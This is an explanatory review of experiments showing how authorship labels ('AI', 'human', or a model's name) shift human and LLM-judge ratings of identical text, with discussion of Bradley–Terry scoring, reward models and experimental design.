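# How Knowing That a Text Was Written by AI, or by Which Model, Changes Human Ratings

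## What raters are asked to do, and what a label adds

People often rate the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them. A label effect is the change in a rating or a choice that comes from a statement about the author while the text stays the same. The statement may name a kind of author ("AI", "human") or a particular model. Researchers first measured such effects on news articles that software had assembled from data, and later on the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The effect matters outside the laboratory because developers and the public use human ratings to compare AI systems, and developers train new systems on those ratings.

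In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, two versions of a paragraph and asked, "Which paragraph is better in terms of readability?" One version was the human-written introduction to a Wikipedia article. The other was the same introduction reworded by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B.

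Some workers saw the paragraphs labeled only "1" and "2". They chose the human version 48.8% of the time, and when they had to guess which version was human, they were wrong half the time. Other workers saw the same pairs labeled "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and they chose the human version 64.8% of the time. For the remaining workers, the researchers secretly swapped the two labels, and the human version was chosen 31.6% of the time. Each percentage is based on 1,800 judgments, and no worker saw more than one of these arrangements. Since the paragraphs were the same throughout, the labels account for both the rise and the fall.

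### Who does the rating, and in what format

Paid annotators do much of the rating that developers train on. OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and chose them with a screening test, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Anthropic's researchers used workers from Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that at one stage roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Practice may have changed since 2022.

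Academic experiments recruit participants from the same marketplaces or from panels of volunteers. Ordinary users also rate AI text, most visibly on Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Visitors type any question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024.

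These groups mostly work in one of two formats. On a rating scale, the rater gives a text a score, as when the InstructGPT contractors scored overall quality from 1 to 7. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two texts and picks one. Ranking is a quick way to collect many pairwise choices. The same contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices. Both scores and choices are called preference data.

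A score depends on the rater's standard, and standards differ between people. Chiang and colleagues collected choices instead because they saw no way to give a crowd of strangers a common grading rubric. Standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share also rose among repeat voters, whom the researchers tracked through an identifier derived from the network address, so harsher newcomers cannot be the whole explanation. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Equal scores from different years may therefore mean different things, while choices seem more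 comparable over time.

Asking raters to choose between two texts has its own weakness, because they must pick one even when the two are nearly equal. A slight lean can then decide the choice, and if most raters lean the same way, a mild preference becomes a large majority. The 33-point gap between the correct and the exchanged marks may reflect only a modest preference in each rater. Raters often disagree even without any label (the InstructGPT contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons), so there are many close calls that a label could tip. The number of texts shown also matters. Haim and Graefe (2017), in *Automated News Better than expected?*, found that readers who saw one article perceived little difference between automated and human-written news, while readers who saw two at once perceived clear differences.

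### From choices to scores

To compare two systems, a researcher needs only a win rate. Ranking forty or a hundred takes some way of combining results, because the pairs do not all meet equally often. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise choices into one strength score per competitor. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

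Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference between strengths matters, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the probabilities unchanged. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

Leaderboards usually report these strengths in Elo points, a scale that comes from chess. The conversion runs through the odds of winning, meaning the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss:

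Elo difference = 400 × log10(odds)

A model that wins 60% of its votes against a rival has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, and multiplying that by 400 gives a lead of about 70 points. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, a win rate of about 91%. Adding leads is equivalent to multiplying odds, so if A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 70, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

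Chatbot Arena started in April 2023 with the Elo method used in chess, which updates both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. In a December 2023 post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, explained why it was changing to Bradley–Terry. A model with fixed weights does not improve or decline as a chess player does, and Arena already had the full record of votes, so LMSYS could ignore the order of the votes. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

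The Elo scale also gives a sense of how large a label's effect can be. In the paragraph experiment, the human versions scored about 106 points above the AI versions when the labels were correct and about 134 points below them when the labels were swapped. These gaps are roughly as large as the one between two generations of OpenAI's models, since GPT-4 Turbo was 105 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the ranking LMSYS published that December. The comparison is loose, because a label can more easily tip a choice between two near-identical paragraphs than one between chat answers, which differ more.

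*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names two of the conditions under which the formula holds: an unbiased process must choose which models are compared, and a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other. The formula has no term for what the rater knew about the source. Unless the analyst adds a term for the label, any votes a model wins because of its name raise its estimated strength exactly as votes for good answers would.

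### Reward models

Developers also train on preference data, usually with a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score used to predict which response people would prefer. The InstructGPT researchers built theirs on the Bradley–Terry relation, in which the difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a person will choose the first over the second. They trained the reward model on the contractors' rankings, then adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

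Reward model training uses the same formula as a leaderboard but has far less data for each item it compares. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts an Arena ranking, in which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, with reward modeling, where annotators typically compare any two responses only once. Extra votes reduce random error, such as a rater clicking the wrong button. But a label that everyone sees can give many raters the same bias, and extra votes would only measure that bias more precisely, not remove it.

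A reward model trained on such votes would learn the label's effect along with everything else that influenced the raters. Zhu and colleagues raise this worry about RLHF, though their experiment does not test it. In ordinary training data such as Anthropic's, both responses came from models, so the label "AI" would have applied to both and could not have favored either, but a model's name could have.

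Ratings from people other than the laboratories' own annotators can also matter. Arena, which called itself LMArena for a time, claims that its users' preferences have already changed how models are trained and which ones get released.

### What counts as a label

Here, a label is any statement shown to a rater about who or what wrote a text, whether or not it is true. Disclosure means showing a rater a true label. In a blind condition, raters see the text with no information about its source, like the workers who saw only "1" and "2". An open-label condition shows true labels, and a swapped-label condition exchanges them on purpose. The experiment on literary style in the next section uses all three conditions. A label effect is called an AI penalty when the label "AI" lowers the rating of an unchanged text.

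Model names raise the same problem outside experiments. A non-anonymized interface is a chat or comparison page on which users can see which model is answering. Arena has one called "Side by Side" in addition to its blind mode, where visitors pick two models and see their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the platform keeps votes from "Side by Side" for research but leaves them out of the public ranking. LMSYS's launch post for the site, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), already restricted its analysis to votes cast while the names were hidden.

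Raters who aren't told a text's source may still guess it, so blind ratings can reflect beliefs about the source even though they are free of label effects. The workers who compared unmarked paragraphs knew that a machine had written one of each pair, because the researchers asked them to identify it. Readers outside experiments also form suspicions unprompted. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analyzed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Reviewers alleged AI authorship in 13 of the 37 critical reviews (35%) of books about generative AI and in 5.7% of those of gardening books.

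### Two questions that need different experiments

To find out whether the word "AI" changes a rating, researchers need to show people the same text under different labels. They can compare the quality of AI and human text by showing people both without labels, though the result depends on the model, the task and the year. Researchers cannot answer either question by showing people a human text and an AI text, each truthfully labeled, because the text and the label change together.

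The confusion predates LLMs, and so does the best illustration of it. *Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2018) reports a December 2014 experiment in which 986 volunteers from a German online panel were asked to rate news reports on soccer and the stock market. Journalists had written some of the reports, and software from a Fraunhofer research institute had generated the others from data. The researchers varied the byline independently of the actual source, so that each report appeared under both a journalist's and a computer's name.

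On average, readers rated the same report slightly higher when the byline credited a journalist. The software's soccer report, for example, scored 2.4 out of 5 for readability under a journalist's byline and 2.1 under a computer's. The byline's effect on ratings of journalistic expertise was too small to distinguish from chance. The text itself affected ratings more than the byline did. Readers found the software's reports more credible but less readable than the journalists'. If the researchers had tested only truthful bylines, they would have seen computer-written news rated more credible and might well have concluded that readers had nothing against computer authors.

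An earlier, smaller Dutch study, which Graefe and colleagues review, had less clear results. In 2014 van der Kaa and Krahmer showed 168 ordinary readers and 64 journalists a computer-written article under a true or a false byline. The ordinary readers rated it about the same under both bylines, if anything slightly higher under the computer's, while the journalists trusted it more under a journalist's byline.

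In *Automated Journalism*, Graefe and Bohlken (2020) pooled 12 experiments with 4,473 participants, including the German one. When only the byline changed, readers rated articles credited to a human higher on credibility, quality and readability, but when each article carried its true byline, they rated automated news higher on credibility and quality.

The effect sizes in that meta-analysis are less reliable than the directions of the effects. For readability under true bylines, it gives human-written news an advantage of 5.1 standard deviations, but the German experiment's own means and standard errors imply an advantage closer to 0.7.

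Later work on LLM text mostly finds an effect in the same direction. Dibia concludes in a 2026 literature review that people consistently rate a text lower when they know it is AI-generated, even when its content is equivalent. The size of the effect is far less settled. A byline changed readability scores by two or three tenths of a point when German readers rated one news report at a time. When Mechanical Turk workers compared two labeled paragraphs, the labels changed a third of all choices.

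## How an experiment separates the label from the text

Some of that difference in size comes from how researchers set up their experiments. Comparing an "AI" label with a "human" label measures something different from comparing an "AI" label with no label, so two sound studies can report very different effects. Most studies use one of three designs. They show a single text under randomly assigned labels, compare a blind condition with an open-label condition, or make that same comparison and add swapped labels.

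### One text under random labels

In the simplest design, everyone reads the same text and researchers randomly assign the label each person sees. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used this design in a survey experiment. Respondents read a policy article, and the researchers randomly chose who would see an AI label with it.

Let Y(human) be the rating a person would give a text labeled "human", and Y(AI) the rating the same person would give that text labeled "AI". Then

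label effect = average Y(human) − average Y(AI)

Researchers can't get a first-time rating of a text from the same person under both labeling conditions. Instead, they randomly assign readers to groups and use one group's average rating to estimate how the other group would have rated the text under the other condition. This works because random assignment should make the groups alike on average in taste, education and attitude toward AI.

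The result depends on what researchers compare the "AI" label with. If they compare it with a "human" label, the difference in ratings combines any penalty for machines with any bonus for people. If they compare it with no label, the difference shows the effect of adding the AI label, but it also depends on what the unlabeled group assumed about the author. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) uses a human label, an AI label and no label.

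The number of texts also matters, because with a single article researchers can't tell whether an AI label affects ratings in general or only for that article. The label might sharply lower ratings of a condolence letter but not affect those of a weather report. The empathy researchers planned to use 100 texts and have 15 people judge each text under each label, for 4,500 judgments in all.

### Blind against open-label

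Other researchers start with two texts, one by an AI system and one by a person. Some raters compare the two blind, and others compare them with true labels. The effect of disclosure is the change in the AI text's win rate between the two groups. This is the right quantity for deciding whether a comparison site should show visitors who wrote each answer.

Comparing a blind condition with an open-label one reveals less about why votes change. Disclosure adds two labels at once, so the AI text may lose votes because raters mark down AI, favor the human author, or both. Because the labels are true, "AI" also always appears on the same text. Suppose the AI story has a flat ending, and the label prompts readers to look for flaws and find it. The AI story would lose votes, but the same label might have done no harm to the human story. The comparison can't distinguish this effect from a general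 dislike of anything called AI.

### Adding swapped labels

Swapping the labels separates the effect of the label from the effect of the text, because each text appears under both labels. Haverals and Martin (2026) applied this design to literary style in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a science fiction version and a lipogram (a text that avoids a chosen letter). For each style, they gave GPT-4 Queneau's plain opening version and a one-line instruction, such as "Rewrite the story as a science fiction version."

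They ran the experiment between April and June 2025 with 580 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Two people ran out of time and 22 failed attention checks, which left 556. Each participant saw five pairs, one version by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and picked the one that better matched the target style. Participants stayed in one condition throughout:

- In the blind condition, the versions carried only the letters "A" and "B", and nothing on the screen or in the instructions mentioned AI.
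- In the open-label condition, the labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4".
- In the swapped-label condition, the same two labels changed places.

Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 language models acting as judges. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges and labels | Blind | Open-label | Swapped-label | Gap (swapped minus open) |
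|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Models, "an award-winning AI" against "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| Models, "AI-authored" against "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |

For people, the label effect is the swapped-label result minus the open-label result:

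61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points

The blind result falls near the middle of this gap. GPT-4's version dropped 7.5 points with true labels (from 55.3% to 47.8%) and rose 6.2 points with swapped labels (from 55.3% to 61.5%). The 1.3-point difference between these changes is well within chance, since each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the label "AI" had only helped readers find real flaws in GPT-4's writing, swapping the labels should have left the result near 55.3%. Zhu and colleagues' paragraph experiment had a larger gap, also split almost evenly, with 16.0 points on one side of the blind result and 17.2 on the other.

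The gap still combines any penalty for AI with any bonus for human authors, because swapping the labels gives GPT-4's version the human label and Queneau's the AI label at once. Separating the two effects would take extra conditions in which only one of the versions had a label.

The 13.7-point gap is also a net figure. Each person judged a pair under only one condition, so the gap is the share of people the human label attracted minus any share it put off. Haverals and Martin could observe both kinds of change in a second experiment with models as judges, because a model can judge the same pair afresh under every condition. In that experiment, 14 models judged texts by all 14, giving 17,596 usable judgments. The gap was 25.8 points, but the models changed their pick between the open-label and swapped-label conditions in 32.5% of cases, so about 29% of picks moved toward the text with the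 human label and about 3% moved away from it.

### How far to trust the 13.7 points

The effect in people persisted under two checks. Each participant gave five answers, which aren't independent, so Haverals and Martin retested the effect with each participant as a single data point. It was still far too large to explain by chance. Some participants might have recognized Queneau's text, but only 8.3% had read the book, and the gap was 14.0 points after excluding them.

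The results for individual styles are much less certain. For 25 of the 30 styles, people chose GPT-4's version more often when it carried the human label. But only about 30 people judged each style in each condition, so the gap for a single style has a margin of error of more than 20 points. In the lipogram, for example, GPT-4 was supposed to avoid the letter "e" but used it nine times. People chose this version less often when the label credited Queneau (18.2%) than when it credited GPT-4 (38.7%), and Haverals and Martin conclude that people applied the rule regardless of the label. They may be right, but the comparison involves only 64 people and the difference could easily be noise.

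Participants judged only how well a text matched a named style, not whether they enjoyed it or would trust its author, and every AI text came from GPT-4, by then an old model. The experiment shows that a label can change such choices, but the size of the effect may well differ for other tasks.

### The model judges

The labels affected the models 2.5 times as strongly as they affected people. The effect went in the same direction for all 13 models, and even the smallest, in Llama 4 Maverick, was larger than the effect in the human participants.

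The original labels named a celebrated author, Queneau, and a piece of software, so some of the gap could reflect his prestige rather than the difference between human and machine. Haverals and Martin tested this by changing the wording. With the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", the gap was 23.1 points, or 23.8 when they switched off the randomness in the models' answers. With "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", it was 19.6. Haverals and Martin call these effects comparable to the original, which seems generous given that the neutral wording removed about a third of the gap and the "award-winning" wording more than two fifths. Most of the effect seems to come from the categories "AI" and "human", but the names and phrasing added a good deal.

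They ran these follow-ups on the models only. How much of the human participants' 13.7 points belongs to Queneau's name is therefore unknown.

The models also had to explain each choice, and their explanations changed with the labels. With true labels, Claude Sonnet 4 picked Queneau's science fiction version and praised invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". With swapped labels, it picked GPT-4's version and criticized the same words as excessive. When a model cited vocabulary in both explanations, it used that argument to favor a different text 31.4% of the time, compared with only 9.0% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they show how a model justified its choice but not necessarily what caused it.

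Other experiments suggest that model judges respond to labels differently. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), an Anthropic judge favored texts whose labels credited a rival company's model, while a Google judge marked such texts down. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and models judged faulty arguments, and labels biased the people more than the models, the opposite of the result for literary style. The task probably matters, since judges can check for a fallacy more objectively than they can assess style.

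### Raters who miss or forget the label

A label can only influence people who notice and understand it. Researchers usually test this afterwards with a manipulation check, which asks participants what the label said. In *Label Over Logic?*, 82.2% of participants answered correctly. The rate was higher among those who saw a plain "AI" or "human" label (86.4% and 87.4%), and some participants confused the labels that described people and AI working together. In a short-fiction experiment, 14% of readers could not recall the label.

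Inattention to the label makes the measured effect smaller. Suppose a label shifts ratings by 10 points among people who notice it and by nothing among those who don't. If 86% notice, the average over everyone is 8.6 points. Statisticians call this average the intention-to-treat estimate. It measures the effect of showing people the label, but understates the effect on people who read the label and believe it.

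Checking whether participants noticed the label matters most when a study finds no effect. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports that disclosing AI use did not change how reviewers rated a programmer's competence. The experiment had no formal label check, so the researchers searched participants' optional comments for mentions of AI and found them in 28 of 238 comments on AI-labeled reviews and 7 of 236 comments on the others. Some participants clearly noticed the disclosure, but we can't tell from the comments how many did. The result is good evidence that showing this disclosure made little difference, but weaker evidence that reviewers don't care about AI use.

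### Dropping people who fail the check

One option is to analyze only the participants who pass the check. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a set of four crowdfunding experiments, excluded the 52 of 318 participants who failed it, then repeated the analysis with everyone included to see whether the findings changed.

Excluding raters who don't remember the label can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the label may affect who remembers it. If people who distrust AI are more likely than others to remember an "AI" label, but equally likely to remember a "human" label, removing those who forgot would leave a larger share of distrustful raters in the AI group than in the human group. The difference in ratings between the groups would then reflect the raters' attitudes as well as the label.

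*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) tests the usual remedies for inattention in simulations, where the true effect is known. Averaging over all participants gave estimates that were too close to zero, as expected. Keeping only those who passed three attention checks, placed before the treatment, also gave substantially biased estimates when the checks were imperfect.

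A third remedy, an instrumental-variable estimate, divides the label's average effect across all participants by how much the label changed their answers to the check. It was badly biased even when the checks were nearly perfect. The method assumes, often wrongly, that a label can affect ratings only through what the check records. For example, someone may mark a text down on seeing the word "AI" but forget the label by the end of the survey. The paper proposes a new estimator that performed well in the same simulations.

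The average over all participants is the safest main result, because its error has a known direction. Haverals and Martin's 22 exclusions are a smaller worry, since they were for inattention, not for forgetting the label, and the three conditions were still almost equal in size, with 186, 185 and 185 people. But passing an attention check doesn't show that a participant read or believed the label, so the 13.7 points are the effect of showing labels to attentive people.

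### Raters who disbelieve the label

Some raters doubt the label. If they ignore it, they weaken the measured effect, just as inattentive raters do. They may also rate a text harshly because they think someone has passed off machine writing as human. In that case a false "human" label could lower a rating, and the experiment would underestimate how much people value human authorship.

Readers are most likely to doubt a label when the text contradicts it. For example, a reader who spots nine forbidden letters in a lipogram may wonder whether Queneau really wrote it. Swapping the labels therefore works best when the two texts are hard to tell apart.

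Researchers can also vary how much people trust the labels. In one design in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), respondents imagine a social media platform that automatically labels AI-generated posts. Some also learn that the system misses some AI posts and wrongly labels some human ones. Everyone then rates the same four posts, so a difference between the groups would show how much the labels' effect depends on people's confidence in them.

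### Unlabeled text is not a neutral baseline

Blind raters may still guess the source. If a share *p* of them assume that AI wrote the text, then, in the simplest case,

blind rating = *p* × (rating if believed AI) + (1 − *p*) × (rating if believed human)

An "AI" label can change the beliefs only of readers who didn't already think AI wrote the text. If *p* is the share of readers who already thought so, the measured difference is (1 − *p*) times the full effect of believing that AI wrote the text. When *p* is one half, for example, the measured difference is half the full effect.

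In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a persuasive chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, and some of them saw a prominent AI label. The label made practically no difference to how far people changed their minds. But 98–99% of participants in every group, including the group without a label, knew that they had been talking with an AI chatbot. When 98% of people already believe this without a label (*p* = 0.98), even a 50-point effect of the belief would appear as a difference of one point. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer this as a possible explanation. Their result shows that labeling an obvious chatbot has little effect on persuasion, but not how people would have responded if they had believed a person was writing.

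The same experiment shows a weakness in label checks. Of the participants who saw no label, 29.5% reported remembering one. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it correctly, but some may have worked out the answer from the conversation rather than remembered the label.

Haverals and Martin tried to prevent guessing by keeping the word "AI" out of the blind condition and not asking those participants about their use of AI tools. Some may have guessed anyway, which would affect the split into 7.5 and 6.2 points because it depends on the blind result. It would not affect the 13.7-point total, which compares two labeled conditions. This is a strong reason to include swapped labels even when researchers are mainly interested in disclosure.

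Another kind of baseline is a neutral label, which keeps the format of a label without naming an author. *Same Text, Different Filename* does this by adding the ending "_v2" to some texts. Removing the label would change both the information raters get and the look of the page or prompt.

### One label per rater, or several

Haverals and Martin kept each person in one condition so that participants would not notice the labels changing and guess the purpose of the study. This design needs a larger sample, because differences between people add noise to every comparison between groups. Anyone who sees "Human-written" beside "AI-generated" can still guess that the researchers care about the difference, and may answer as they think they should. The empathy researchers avoided that contrast by giving each participant the same label, or none, on all five texts.

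Other researchers have each person rate a text twice. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants did this for four texts. They rated the author of each text, learned that AI had generated or edited a stated percentage of it, and answered the same questions again. Comparing each person's two sets of ratings cancels out differences in how strictly people rate.

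When participants rate each text before and after learning its source, the experiment measures how they revise a rating they have already given. The revised rating may differ from the one they would have given if they had seen the label first. Some will stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Others will change it because being asked the same questions again suggests that they should. From the second text on, participants expect a disclosure, so even their first rating of each text is no longer truly blind. A group that rated everything twice without disclosure would show how much ratings change on their own.

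### The cost of false labels

Any experiment that labels AI text as human-written misleads its participants. Researchers usually submit such studies for ethics review and explain the deception afterwards. Haverals and Martin had approval from Princeton's review board, and the empathy researchers debriefed every participant.

False labels can credit Queneau with GPT-4's work, which a site that labels its content truthfully would never do. The swapped-label condition is therefore better for testing whether the label itself is responsible for a difference in ratings, while the open-label and blind conditions better show what a disclosure policy would do.

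Researchers can vary labels freely when the judges are models, because nobody has to be debriefed afterward. In one run from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored a list of story ideas that another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had selected. The prompt's opening phrase described the list as "your own selection", and the rest of the prompt was identical to the unlabeled version.

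## Ratings of stories and poems

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, studied whether readers enjoy a story or think it is good, rather than how well it matches a style, which Haverals and Martin tested. They ran 16 online experiments with 27,491 people in the United States between March 2023 and June 2024. They preregistered each one, meaning they filed their plans before collecting the data.

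Each participant read one short text, randomly labeled as the work of an AI system (for example, "the Artificial Intelligence (AI) tool ChatGPT") or a person (usually "a participant in a prior study"). ChatGPT wrote the texts in 15 of the 16 experiments. In the first five experiments, participants rated creativity, quality and enjoyment from 1 to 7. Most of the later experiments measured the text's overall appeal.

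The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a statement from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. That is about a third of a point for a text that scores 5.3, a typical rating in these experiments. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary written for publishers, reports that the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments and had a Cohen's d of 0.24. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual ratings. With a d of 0.24, someone who reads a text under the human label rates it higher than someone who reads it under the AI label about 57% of the time.

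No group read the text without a label, so part of the 6.2% difference may come from raters scoring text higher when it was labeled as human-written. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) compares disclosure with no information. When raters learned that ChatGPT had generated content for a creative story, they scored it lower on all five measures, including grammar and vocabulary, and were less willing to shortlist it. This suggests the human label does not explain the whole difference.

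### Attempts to remove the penalty

Raj told Dolan (2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*) how the team tried to "break" the effect. They started with the text, expecting readers to object most to AI writing that sounds personal.

In March 2023, 1,342 people read ChatGPT poems about impermanence, regret or memory. Each poem had a first-person and a third-person version that were otherwise almost identical. Labeling the poems as AI-written lowered enjoyment of the first-person versions from 4.99 to 4.58 but barely changed enjoyment of the third-person ones (4.68 to 4.64). The same researchers then ran a similar study with GPT-4 prose stories and 2,753 new participants. This time the label lowered creativity and quality ratings by about 0.2 points for both points of view. Enjoyment still fell more for first-person stories (0.43 points against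 0.24), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

In an experiment with 2,755 people, the penalty did not differ reliably between poems and prose, or among neutral, happy and sad texts.

Changing the characters gave contradictory results. Among 2,739 people, the AI label lowered enjoyment of stories about humans from 5.11 to 4.73 but left enjoyment of stories about aliens almost unchanged (4.55 and 4.56). In a follow-up with 3,510 people, the alien stories were no longer clearly unaffected, and the label lowered creativity and quality ratings unusually much for stories about animals, which it had not done before. With so many combinations of characters and ratings, a few exceptions will appear by chance, and those that don't recur are probably due to chance.

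The team next kept the stories the same and changed the rating conditions. The table shows average appeal ratings from four of these experiments.

| What participants did or read | Human label | AI label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the text's artistry | 5.68 | 5.28 | 0.40 |
| Judged its objective quality and coherence | 5.79 | 5.34 | 0.45 |
| Read an article on AI's emotional abilities first | 5.51 | 5.08 | 0.43 |
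| Read an article on AI's cognitive abilities first | 5.56 | 5.08 | 0.48 |
| Read an article on quantum computing first | 5.62 | 5.29 | 0.33 |
| Read no article first | 5.58 | 5.37 | 0.21 |
| Saw a plain author label | 5.57 | 5.42 | 0.15 |
| Saw an author with a name, gender and picture | 5.91 | 5.25 | 0.66 |
| Saw a plain author label (repeat) | 5.87 | 5.53 | 0.34 |
| Saw an author with a name, gender and picture (repeat) | 5.90 | 5.47 | 0.43 |

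**Judging instructions.** Asking 3,590 readers to judge objective quality did not shrink the AI penalty. It should have if these readers, like people in earlier research, resisted algorithms more in matters of pleasure than in practical ones.

**The AI's abilities.** The researchers pretested the article on AI's emotional abilities to make sure it raised readers' opinion of those abilities. In the main experiment, which had 1,526 participants, the penalty was no smaller among people who read either article about AI. It was larger than among people who read nothing first, but the difference could have been due to chance.

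Giving the AI a name and a gender did not change the penalty for the AI label. Adding a picture and warmer language increased the penalty, because the personal details raised the human author's score and lowered the AI's. That result came from an experiment with 864 people, and two repeats with 909 and 908 people did not reproduce it. The researchers also asked the 864 participants whether they would give up a $0.10 bonus to read another text. The label had no detectable effect on that decision, so the penalty in ratings may not carry over to what readers do.

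**Human–AI collaboration.** Readers rated texts credited to a person who had used AI as a tool no higher than texts credited to AI alone. In an experiment with 1,799 people, texts credited to a person using AI scored 5.22 for appeal, against 5.40 for those credited to an AI model alone and 5.70 for those credited to a person alone. A later experiment with 665 people compared the three kinds of author directly and again found that crediting a person with AI help lowered ratings about as much as crediting AI alone.

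In the last of the 16 experiments, 1,572 people read five winning stories from the *Writer's Digest* short story competitions of 2018 to 2022. The team presumed that people had written them without AI, so the "AI" label would have been false. Appeal fell by 0.39 points whether the label credited an AI model or a person working with one. The drop was as large as for most of the ChatGPT texts, so it doesn't depend on flaws in ChatGPT's prose.

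The team also tested whether the label gave readers mixed feelings. In two experiments, with 423 and 1,280 people, participants rated a text's good and bad qualities separately, and the researchers combined the answers into an ambivalence score. The label did not change that score, but it lowered the text's appeal in both experiments.

### The role of authenticity

Raj and colleagues argue that readers like a text less when they believe AI wrote it because it seems less authentic to them. They tested this with mediation analysis, which separates the part of the label's effect that passes through perceived authenticity from the rest.

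One of the experiments with a named author shows how the split works. The AI label lowered authenticity ratings by 0.573 points. Among people who saw the same label, each extra point of authenticity went with 0.588 extra points of appeal. The part that passes through authenticity is therefore

−0.573 × 0.588 ≈ −0.337

Appeal fell by 0.333 points in total, almost all of it through authenticity. *The authenticity penalty* reports a similar split for the pooled data, with authenticity accounting for 0.292 points of a 0.327-point fall.

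These numbers are limited evidence that lower authenticity caused the penalty, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but only measured authenticity. Someone who enjoys a story may call it authentic for that reason, and the analysis would then attribute the penalty to authenticity even if authenticity had played no part. Other measures also accounted for the penalty in the experiment with GPT-4 stories, where the label's effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how human, meaningful or moving readers found the text. Raj and colleagues preferred authenticity as the explanation because it accounted for the penalty in every experiment that measured it, and because it made intuitive sense across different kinds of writing. They also tested whether AI authorship threatened readers' sense of identity, but this explained none of the penalty.

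### An early experiment without a penalty

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (March 2023), an earlier working paper by the same three researchers, describes a pilot in which 1,383 people read ChatGPT's accounts of the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the *Mona Lisa*. Half of the accounts were factual and half were invented, and each was labeled as written by either ChatGPT or "an author". The label made no significant difference to ratings of creativity, quality or enjoyment for either the factual or the invented accounts.

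The sample was large enough to make this a real exception. With two groups of equal size, d can be recovered from the test statistic F and the number of participants N:

d ≈ 2 × √F / √N = 2 × √1.30 / √1,383 ≈ 0.06

That is the largest of the three gaps, and its margin of error is about 0.11, so the pilot rules out an average penalty of 0.24 for those texts.

The working paper concluded from the pilot and the poetry experiment that readers mind AI authorship mainly when a text expresses human experience. Later experiments did not support this, since readers marked down many kinds of prose stories for AI authorship, in either point of view. These experiments also did not confirm an early hint that people familiar with AI tools penalize AI writing less. Raj withdrew the working paper in June 2024.

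Raj and colleagues left the pilot out of their pooled analysis because it included non-fiction, and report that adding it changes little. They suggest that early results might differ from later ones because ChatGPT was still a novelty in March 2023 and because newer models wrote better stories. No experiment has isolated either factor, so it remains unclear why the pilot's readers were indifferent.

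### A smaller experiment with no clear effect

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, also found no reliable penalty, using more recent texts. In May 2025 they had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two uplifting summer stories of about 200 words each, *Firefly Summer* and *The Endless Summer*. They recruited 300 Americans through Prolific and showed each person one story. One group saw the line "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer," another saw "Author: Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing," and a third saw no author line.

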